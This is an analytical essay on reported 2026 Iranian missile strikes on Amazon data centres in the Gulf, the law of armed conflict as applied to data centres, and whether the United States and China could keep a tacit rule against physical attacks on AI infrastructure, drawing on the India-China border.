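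The Guards claimed in July that their cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on AWS's status page. Bloomberg later identified damage at two sites in European satellite images, but the images could not show how severe it was (Drecksler, 2026, *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles*). The missiles probably interrupted few services because the Bahrain region had been offline since April, and it is impossible to say how much of the permanent data loss they caused.

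Georgia Tech cites a single report in The Jerusalem Post for the strike in Tehran, and says only that American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile. If the report is right, Iran's enemies hit a data centre ten days after Iran did.

### Iran's reasons and its lists of targets

Iran gave a different reason for each of the three attacks it claimed in Bahrain. In March the Fars news agency said the aim was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. In April the Guards called their attack retaliation for "assassinations" of Iranians, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). In July they said they were responding to the American bombing of a nuclear power station under construction at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian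 cruise missiles*.

The range of threatened targets also widened. On 11 March, the day of the reported strike on Bank Sepah's data centre, the Guards threatened "economic centres and banks" linked to the United States and Israel. The timing suggests a reply in kind. The Tasnim news agency, which is close to the Guards, published a list of American technology companies' offices and infrastructure, according to Grenada Chronicle. On 31 March Iranian state media threatened a dozen or more companies, including Apple, HP and Palantir, which makes military software. The threats seem to have depended more on the companies' nationality than on whether a particular building served an army.

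RUSI's analysts, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia, think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces were using the data centres it hit in March. They suggest that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, send a message to supporters of American military power, and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war, with any damage to military computing a secondary benefit. Georgia Tech raises a simpler possibility, that Iran may have hit the data centres because they were easy targets, being large, fragile and without air defences of their own. They were a small share of the civilian sites that Iranian weapons hit, which included airports and hotels.

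Both explanations fit the evidence better than Iran's claim in March that it attacked the data centres to learn what they did, because an army would learn little about that by setting them on fire.

### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of armed conflict governs how states fight, and it binds the attacker and the victim alike, whoever started the war. Its main rules on targets appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined that treaty, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published in March 2026, explains that the same rules bind them as customary law. An attacker has to work through them in order:

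1. **Effective contribution.** Everything that is not a military objective is a civilian object, and nobody may target it. A data centre can become a military objective if an army uses it, or is going to use it, in a way that contributes effectively to military action. Storing intelligence or running targeting software is enough. A contract between Amazon and an army is not, because the building itself has to serve the army. Nor is it enough that the army once trained an AI model there.
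2. **Definite military advantage.** Damaging the building must bring the attacker a concrete gain in the circumstances of the moment. A speculative gain does not count. Backups elsewhere reduce the gain but do not usually cancel it.
3. **Doubt.** If the attacker is unsure, the prevailing view is that it must treat the building as civilian.
4. **Proportionality.** Even against a military objective, the attacker may not cause civilian harm that it expects to be excessive compared with the military advantage.
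5. **Precautions.** The attacker must take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm, for instance by choosing another weapon.

Lawyers disagree about the fourth and fifth steps when soldiers and civilians share a building. The United States and Israel hold that a building that cannot be hit in part is a military objective as a whole, so the attacker need not weigh damage to its civilian contents. The ICRC and many others hold that the attacker must still weigh harm to the civilian parts.

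Suppose a data centre has 1,000 servers. An army runs software for choosing targets on 50 of them, and the other 950 serve banks and a group of hospitals. The enemy knows this and considers firing a missile. The army's use makes the building a military objective on either view, provided that losing the 50 servers would hamper the army. The attacker then has to decide what goes on the civilian side of the scale:

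| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of the 950 civilian servers | Does not count | Counts |
| Loss of the civilian data on them | Does not count | Disputed, because lawyers disagree on whether data is an object |
| Death or injury of staff and neighbours | Counts | Counts |
| Deaths of patients when hospital systems fail | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
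| Bank customers unable to see their accounts for a day | Does not count | Does not count |

The last row is surprising because the banks are the main reason most people would want the building spared. Just Security treats disruption to banking as mere inconvenience unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. A long payments outage might cause such harm, but an attacker would struggle to predict it.

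If the army could move its software to another site within minutes, the attacker would gain very little from the missile strike. In the ICRC's view, destroying 950 civilian servers for that gain could well be excessive, and the attacker must also use a narrower method if one is feasible, such as hacking the army's servers or hitting only the wing that houses them. In the American view, the civilian servers do not count, and only the danger to people and to other buildings could make the attack unlawful.

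Nobody outside the armed forces and Amazon can complete this exercise for the real sites. The American armed forces use AWS and reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude on it during the strikes on Iran. But American rules generally require cloud companies to store government data inside the United States or on military premises, unless an official approves an exception. Just Security says an army would more likely use a Gulf data centre to run AI close to the fighting, where delays matter, than to store files. It adds that there is no known public evidence that any army did either.

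Just Security therefore does not reach a final verdict on the March attacks, but Iran's explanation counts heavily against it. The law requires an attacker to establish a building's role before attacking, and Iran said it attacked to find out what that role was. Its later reasons are no better, because neither the killing of Iranians nor the bombing of a nuclear site shows that an Amazon building was helping anyone fight. The same test applies to Bank Sepah. A state bank's computers are civilian unless they contribute effectively to military action, and state ownership alone does not show that they do.

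An attacker who wanted to obey the law would also have trouble finding out whose work a data centre handles. RUSI points out that cloud companies do not publish their clients or where they keep each client's work, and they can shift that work between buildings and countries. Given that doubt, the presumption in favour of civilian status should protect most commercial data centres most of the time, but it did not do so in this war.

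### Which limits did the attacks test?

A custom of sparing commercial data centres would require each side to expect the other to follow it. Iran showed no sign of such an expectation in March, and if the report from Tehran is right, the United States or Israel showed none either. The lack of known earlier attacks had been weak evidence of a custom, because few wars had put large commercial data centres within easy reach of an enemy with a reason to hit them.

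Iran's attacks also did not respect the older, broader rule that protects civilian objects. Iran struck hotels and airports in the same weeks, so the case does not show that data centres are less protected than other civilian buildings. Iran did not attack to stop anyone from building superintelligence, as a state would under MAIM. As far as anyone has shown, it hit ordinary cloud services, which are close to the only category the MAIM proposal would exempt.

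The attacks did not test a limit between two nuclear-armed states. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and neither do the UAE and Bahrain, where the data centres stood. The buildings were American-owned, which gave the United States a stake in them, and its nuclear arsenal did not deter Iran from hitting them. But the United States was already bombing Iran and had helped to kill its leader, so Iran had little peace left to lose by breaking a limit.

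AWS has a third Middle Eastern region in Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, and none of the attacks listed above took place there. This is weak evidence that nuclear weapons deter such attacks, because Israel also has far better air defences than its neighbours, and Iran had other reasons to punish the Gulf states. Nuclear weapons have not protected data centres from hackers. Georgia Tech notes that in 2024 Ukrainians destroyed data in a Russian data centre with military ties, without damaging a building.

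Iran tried to attach a condition to its attacks. According to China Daily, the Guards said they had warned that more American and Israeli strikes could lead to attacks on technology companies. American restraint over Manchuria in the Korean War was also conditional, but that condition concerned the same kind of action on both sides of one river. Iran, by contrast, was offering to spare Amazon if its enemies stopped killing Iranians, and it later answered an attack on a nuclear site with one on a data centre. Such exchanges are a poor basis for a tacit limit because each side has to guess which target the other will hit in response to a given act.

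### How companies and governments responded

Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions but did not withdraw from the Gulf. In September it said it was replacing damaged equipment in the UAE and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Investors also had strong reasons to stay. Kahn lists cheap energy, abundant money and plans such as Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States.

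Much of the public discussion was about protecting the buildings. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences. Fences and guards stop intruders but not drones. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that knocking out some of the cooling units can take a site offline, so an attacker doesn't need to hit the servers.

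Others wanted governments to class data centres as critical infrastructure. RUSI notes that regulations in the European Union, Britain and the United States already do so, and expects other governments to come under pressure to do the same. This classification can require owners to prepare for attacks, but it places no obligation on an enemy.

Just Security places some responsibility on the armed forces that use commercial clouds. The law requires them to take feasible steps to keep civilians out of danger, for example by putting military data in separate buildings. South Korea built its own military data centre, so when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services did not suffer. Israel argues that government-owned centres cannot match what the big technology companies offer. If so, separation would leave armies with worse computing services, and they will be slow to choose it.

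The best opportunity for a rule on attacks against data centres was the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026. According to Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), its first point declared that both countries and their allies would end military operations "on all fronts" and not use force against each other. That general promise would have covered data centres. The summaries in Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) and The Week's *'End of war'* (2026) list terms on shipping, the nuclear programme, sanctions and reconstruction, but neither mentions data centres.

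A general ceasefire protects a building only while the ceasefire lasts. President Trump declared this one over on 10 July, as Elimam, Abouhassira and Mills reported in *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (2026), and Iran announced its cruise-missile attack on Amazon eleven days later. The agreement that protects Indian and Pakistani nuclear installations is meant to hold when the two countries are fighting, and a rule for data centres would need to do the same.

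The ICRC seems to have come closest to seeking such protection when it appealed at the United Nations in the week of the July attack. But it asked states to respect existing law, which already forbids attacks on civilian data centres. No government is known to have proposed a separate ban in response to the attacks.

Iran has continued to threaten data centres. On 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, who heads its top security council, said on American television that American-owned AI data centres in the Gulf were targets, according to Global Rift's *Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It* (2026).

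## Could rivals keep a comparable rule for strikes on AI infrastructure?

The United States and China would have far more to lose by attacking each other's data centres than Iran had in the Gulf. They could probably keep a rule against physical strikes on AI infrastructure as long as they only compete. The rule would be much less reliable if they went to war, or if one of them believed the other was about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

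Specialists usually compare AI deterrence with the Cold War, not with the Himalayan border. The conditions drawn from the border, and the judgements about how well each possible rule would meet them, are therefore inferences rather than findings from that literature.

### Six conditions from the border

The no-firing rule lasted for decades, broke down briefly in 2020 and then recovered. Six things seem to have helped:

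1. A breach was obvious. Nobody mistakes a gunshot for a shove.
2. Both sides knew where the rule applied. They disagreed about the LAC, but the custom covered every face-off, so soldiers could follow it without a map.
3. Breaking the rule gained little. A patrol that opened fire might win a ridge, but it would not win a war.
4. The rivals could still press each other below the limit, by patrolling, camping, building roads and, at worst, brawling.
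5. Commanders controlled the weapons. Forward troops carried unloaded rifles, and India's artillery needed clearance from the government.
6. Channels existed to repair a breach. Days after the warning shots of September 2020, the two foreign ministers met and reaffirmed the border agreements.

One border is not enough evidence to tell which of these conditions are essential. The fourth also did great harm, since brawling below the limit killed at least 24 men at Galwan.

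For AI infrastructure, physical strikes are the closest parallel to guns, and cyberattacks are the closest parallel to clubs. Delaney observes that cyberattacks are "already normalized", whereas physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are not. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that people see training an AI model as normal and legitimate, but firing missiles at a data centre as "beyond the pale". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China, and that past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. Governments therefore already treat cyberattacks and physical strikes as different in kind, and a rule would only have to preserve that difference.

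But this is weak evidence that the United States and China already have a tacit limit. They have not fought each other since the Korean War, so they have had little reason to bomb each other's data centres.

Governments have good control over missiles but poor control over cyberattacks. National leaders decide whether to fire a missile at a nuclear-armed rival, while hackers may work for contractors or criminal gangs that a government supervises loosely or not at all. Wildeford and Delaney also imagine attacks by swarms of AI systems with no clear operator. No government could credibly promise restraint for such a swarm, and the victim would not know whom to punish.

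The United States and China have weaker channels for repairing a breach than India and China have on the LAC, where local commanders meet several times a year. There are military hotlines between Washington and Beijing, but they help only if both sides are willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the two defence chiefs.

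Patell and Guest write that regular diplomacy provides the forums and relationships in which governments can negotiate and monitor more serious commitments. It also helps a government find out whether its rival believes its assurances and whether that rival is considering a preventive attack. They regard private assurances alone as cheap talk, since a government gives up nothing by making them. On the China–India border, though, such assurances were enough to restore the ban on shooting, because both governments already wanted to stop. The United States and China would need similar contacts in place before a crisis.

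### Five possible rules

A rule could restrict the weapon, the harm, the target or the place. Here are five versions:

| Rule | What counts as a breach | Who could see it | What it leaves permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No physical strikes on AI infrastructure | A missile, drone, aircraft or sabotage team damages a site | For missiles, almost anyone; for sabotage teams, perhaps only the owner | Spying, cyberattacks, sanctions, limits on chip exports |
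| No attacks expected to kill | An attack by any means that the attacker expected to cause deaths | The victim can count deaths, but only the attacker knows what it expected | Missiles at empty buildings, most cyberattacks |
| No attacks on listed civilian facilities | An attack by any means on a site on an agreed list | The owner, if it detects the attack | Any attack on an unlisted site |
| No attacks on shared power and water supply | Deliberate disruption of a network that also serves the public | Everyone notices an outage, but few can tell what caused it | Attacks on the data centre itself or on its private power plant |
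| No strikes on the rival's home territory | A physical strike on any target inside the rival's borders | Almost anyone | Strikes on the rival's sites abroad, cyberattacks anywhere |

All five leave the rivals some way to press each other. Control of the weapons and repair of a breach depend more on the two governments than on the wording of the rule. The rules differ most on the remaining three conditions:

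| Rule | Is a breach obvious? | Is it clear where the rule applies? | Does breaking it gain little? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No physical strikes on AI infrastructure | Usually | Mostly | Usually, unless one side is about to gain a decisive lead |
| No attacks expected to kill | No | No | It depends on the target |
| No attacks on listed civilian facilities | Only for physical attacks | Yes, once the lists exist | Yes, if the sites really are civilian |
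| No attacks on shared power and water supply | Partly | Partly | Not always |
| No strikes on the rival's home territory | Yes | Yes, except for Taiwan | Not in a war |

The ban on physical strikes comes closest to "no guns" because nobody has to judge how big a strike was or what the building was being used for. The biggest gap is sabotage by people on the ground, which may look like an accident or an ordinary crime.

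The rivals would also need to decide whether the ban covers hacking that breaks equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues count cyberattacks that make AI chips fail more often as one of the milder forms of sabotage. A rule based on the means of attack would permit these cyberattacks, but one based on damage would forbid them. The rule based on means is easier to apply, because chips also fail on their own and the owner may never learn why.

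A ban on attacks expected to kill has the most obvious moral appeal, but it would be the hardest to enforce because nobody outside the attacking government can check what it expected. Even the men who fought with clubs at Galwan could hardly have predicted how many would die. A government could fire a missile at a data centre at night and say it believed the building was empty. If its cyberattack shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, it could say it had not foreseen the deaths.

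Lists of protected sites would follow the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan. Those two governments could define a nuclear installation largely by the material inside it, but there is no test that simple for a civilian data centre. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. China might therefore reject an American company's claim that its data centre was civilian. Each government would also be tempted to list its most advanced AI project to protect it. The two governments could start with sites that neither has much reason to attack, such as those that keep hospital and bank records, but the list would then protect few sites that were in danger.

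Power and water are more tempting targets. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a qualitative model of national competition over AI in which growth depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and a shortage of any one holds back the rest. Even a country with plenty of chips gains little if it cannot power or cool them. A rival could therefore slow a country's whole AI industry by disrupting its electricity or water supply.

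The voluntary United Nations norms would give some support to a rule protecting shared supplies. The American threat of a nuclear reply to a devastating cyberattack, which Wildeford and Delaney find in the 2018 nuclear posture review, would also support it. But power cuts often happen without any attack, and a rule about shared networks would not protect a data centre that had its own power station. The rule might even lead an attacker to strike the data centre instead, though that would be better for the neighbours.

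A ban on strikes on home territory has the clearest boundary and a good precedent in the Yalu River, which American bombers did not cross in the Korean War. But it would restrict much more than the other rules, because it protects every missile base and port as well as every data centre. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to hit Chinese launchers on the mainland. Because China regards Taiwan as its own territory and the United States does not claim it, the rule would also leave China free to strike Taiwan's chip factories, on which American AI companies depend. It would not protect American-owned data centres in the Gulf either.

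The ban on physical strikes is the best of the five for rivals that are not at war, but it would be very hard to keep once they were fighting. Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already begun over Taiwan. In principle, a ban on strikes on home territory would suit a war better, because a front line or a coast gives both sides an obvious place to stop. However, the rivals would have to give up far more to keep it.

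### How much patience would the rule need?

In the repeated-game model of the LAC, an army keeps the no-firing rule if it gives enough weight to the next face-off compared with this one. With the original illustrative numbers, that weight, d, has to be at least 0.4. Numbers chosen to resemble attacks on AI infrastructure raise it:

| Case | Chance that a breach is detected and punished (q) | Value of breaking the rule alone (T) | Smallest d at which the rule holds |
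|---|---|---|---|
| Gunfire on the LAC | 1 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Covert cyber sabotage | 0.2 | 5 | 0.77 |
| An open strike to stop a decisive lead | 1 | 50 | 0.94 |
| Covert sabotage to stop a decisive lead | 0.2 | 50 | 0.99 |

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI, so the table can only show which way the threshold moves and roughly how sensitive it is.

Covert sabotage has a low q because the victim may never know about it. A company that finds an intruder may still not know who sent it. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate how another country's hackers code and communicate. Generous and colleagues make the general point that an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might get caught. A promise not to sabotage AI projects covertly would therefore be very hard to uphold, which is a good reason to leave covert cyberattacks out of the rule.

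An open strike to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead is easy to detect, but the attacker may think its survival depends on the strike and so care much less about losing the benefits of future restraint. *Refining MAIM*, an essay that criticises MAIM, likewise argues that immense stakes and uncertainty make deterrence over AI volatile.

The threshold of 0.94 probably understates this problem. Patell and Guest argue that states usually hold each other to their promises through repeated dealings, and that a state with a decisive lead might no longer care how others treated it. Similarly, a state that is falling behind has no good future to protect by keeping the rule if it expects its rival to dominate it either way. In the model, the rule then fails however patient that state is.

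American analysts are already discussing strikes of this kind. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that the report's author, Jacob Stokes, wants the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's progress and to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres.

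The gain from such a strike may be smaller than a frightened government thinks. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that even a state with a massive lead in AI could not fully impose its will on a rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The leading state could never test a disarming attack on the real target, so it could hardly be confident of success. Wildeford and Delaney add that the owner of a destroyed data centre can rebuild it or move the training elsewhere. If they are right, T is well below 50. But leaders act on what they believe, and a government that expects its rival to dominate it would not be reassured to hear that this is merely unlikely.

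War between the United States and China would also be far worse than a gunfight on a mountain. The table sets P, the payoff when both sides break the rule, at 0. If P is −50 instead, the threshold for an open strike falls from 0.94 to 0.47. The Manchurian airfields in the Korean War were a similar case. The threat of war deters an attacker only if it believes its victim would retaliate, and the victim would suffer from that war too.

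### Would the rule disarm MAIM?

MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage, so its supporters could object that a rule sparing AI facilities would let a state build superintelligence without fear of attack. This objection is strong against a ban on all attacks but much weaker against a ban on physical strikes alone. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to improve their ability to disrupt dangerous AI projects with cyberattacks so that they can avoid physical attacks.

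The objection becomes stronger if cyberattacks stop working. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that deterrence by sabotage requires AI projects to have a middling level of security, high enough to keep their models away from terrorists and other non-state groups but low enough for rival states to see what the projects are doing and interfere. If security rises above that level, missiles may be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardened its project and dismissed demands for negotiation, other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They do not say what these would be, but a ban on physical strikes would presumably rule some of them out.

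However, states that promised not to strike AI infrastructure would still have their missiles. Indian and Chinese soldiers kept their rifles under the no-firing rule, and each army knew that the other might use them if the fighting became serious enough. A state planning a secret bid for superintelligence could not be sure that a rival would keep the ban if that rival believed its survival was at stake. The ban would mainly discourage attacks over lesser fears, such as a vague report about a new data centre.

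That seems a good bargain for people who support MAIM because they want to avoid war. People who consider a rival's superintelligence a greater danger than war could reasonably refuse it. The two governments might compromise by protecting only sites that accept inspection, which would keep the threat of strikes against secret projects. But they would have to agree on what counts as an adequate inspection, and the rule would be much less simple.

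### What if one building does two jobs?

A data centre used to answer customers' questions today may be used to help train a new model next month, so it is hard to spare only ordinary services from strikes.

Clancy and Naugle describe some physical differences between training a model and running a finished one for customers. Training involves long, intensive computing, usually in dedicated facilities, and draws power fairly steadily, while the power used to run finished models varies more. By the estimates they cite, a rack of servers used for training is likely to draw 100 kilowatts or more, compared with 15 to 30 for a rack that runs finished models. In principle, inspectors could use such differences to tell the two apart. But Clancy and Naugle say that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need almost as much concentrated computing as training does. The difference will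 probably shrink as people use more agents.

This is a serious problem for a list of civilian sites, and for MAIM's own proposal to spare consumer services. It matters much less for a ban on physical strikes, because the ban covers a data centre whatever it is used for. A "no guns" rule has the same advantage over one that lets soldiers shoot only at dangerous opponents.

A drawback of this simplicity is that the ban also protects military computing. Rivals might accept that in peacetime, when they don't intend to bomb each other's headquarters either. In a war, an army would not willingly spare a building that its enemy was using to choose targets, and the law of armed conflict would not always require it to. For a ban to survive a war, rivals would need to separate military from civilian computing, which would bring back the sorting problem.

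### Would banning missiles lead to more hacking?

A ban on physical strikes could make cyber sabotage safer for the government behind it, which would have less reason to fear a missile in reply. The ban on gunfire similarly made fighting with clubs safer. This is the stability–instability paradox again, at a different level of violence.

The danger of sabotage is real, but a ban on strikes would probably not add much to it. States already hack each other without expecting missiles in return. On the border, too, the no-firing rule was probably not the main cause of the brawls. In AI, fear of a rival's progress would motivate sabotage with or without a ban.

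A more serious worry is that cyberattacks have no obvious stopping point. They range from copying a file to blacking out a city, and the steps between differ mostly by degree. In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, Hurel and Mott discuss "pre-positioning", in which hackers gain access to a system so that they can disrupt it later. They also urge governments to work out where the red lines for cyber operations lie, and when crossing one amounts to a use of force under international law. Like a soldier who brings a nail-studded rod to a face-off, an intruder waiting inside a power network has not hurt anybody yet, but the other side has reason to suspect that he plans to.

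If a cyberattack did enough damage, the victim might respond with missiles, breaking the ban on physical strikes. The ban therefore needs to be paired with a rule against attacking shared power and water supplies by any means. This second rule would limit hacking where it is most likely to kill people or provoke a military response.

The border record gives only modest grounds for confidence in the second rule, on power and water. The ban on force failed there repeatedly, but the ban on shooting mostly held anyway. A ban on physical strikes could likewise be worth having even if the second rule turned out to be much weaker.

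### Is a valley too different from a data centre?

Galwan is a remote valley with no large settlement, and neither country's survival depended on it. Soldiers there may have mostly refrained from killing each other because so little was at stake. A leading AI campus, by contrast, can cost tens of billions of dollars, and Clancy and Naugle put the Stargate site in the UAE at $30 billion.

The pressure on a rule depends more on what an attacker would gain by breaking it than on the size of the investment. In ordinary competition, a strike on one campus would delay one company while its competitors carried on, and would risk a war with a nuclear power. The comparison with the border is reasonable in that situation.

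The comparison with the border fails when one side thinks time is running out. An army that lost a ridge on the LAC could try to recover it by negotiation, as China did when India occupied the heights south of Pangong Tso. A government that expected its rival to reach superintelligence within months would not expect a second chance. Nothing comparable happened on the border between 1975 and 2020, so we cannot infer from its long peace whether a rule would hold in such an emergency.

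Both sides also need to have similar amounts to lose. China and the United States both have large AI industries, though the American one has more computing power. Russia has much less to protect. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their models. A promise to spare Russian data centres would matter little to Moscow, so to keep Russia to the rule, its rivals would have to offer something else, such as a share in the benefits of AI or a believable promise not to use AI against it.
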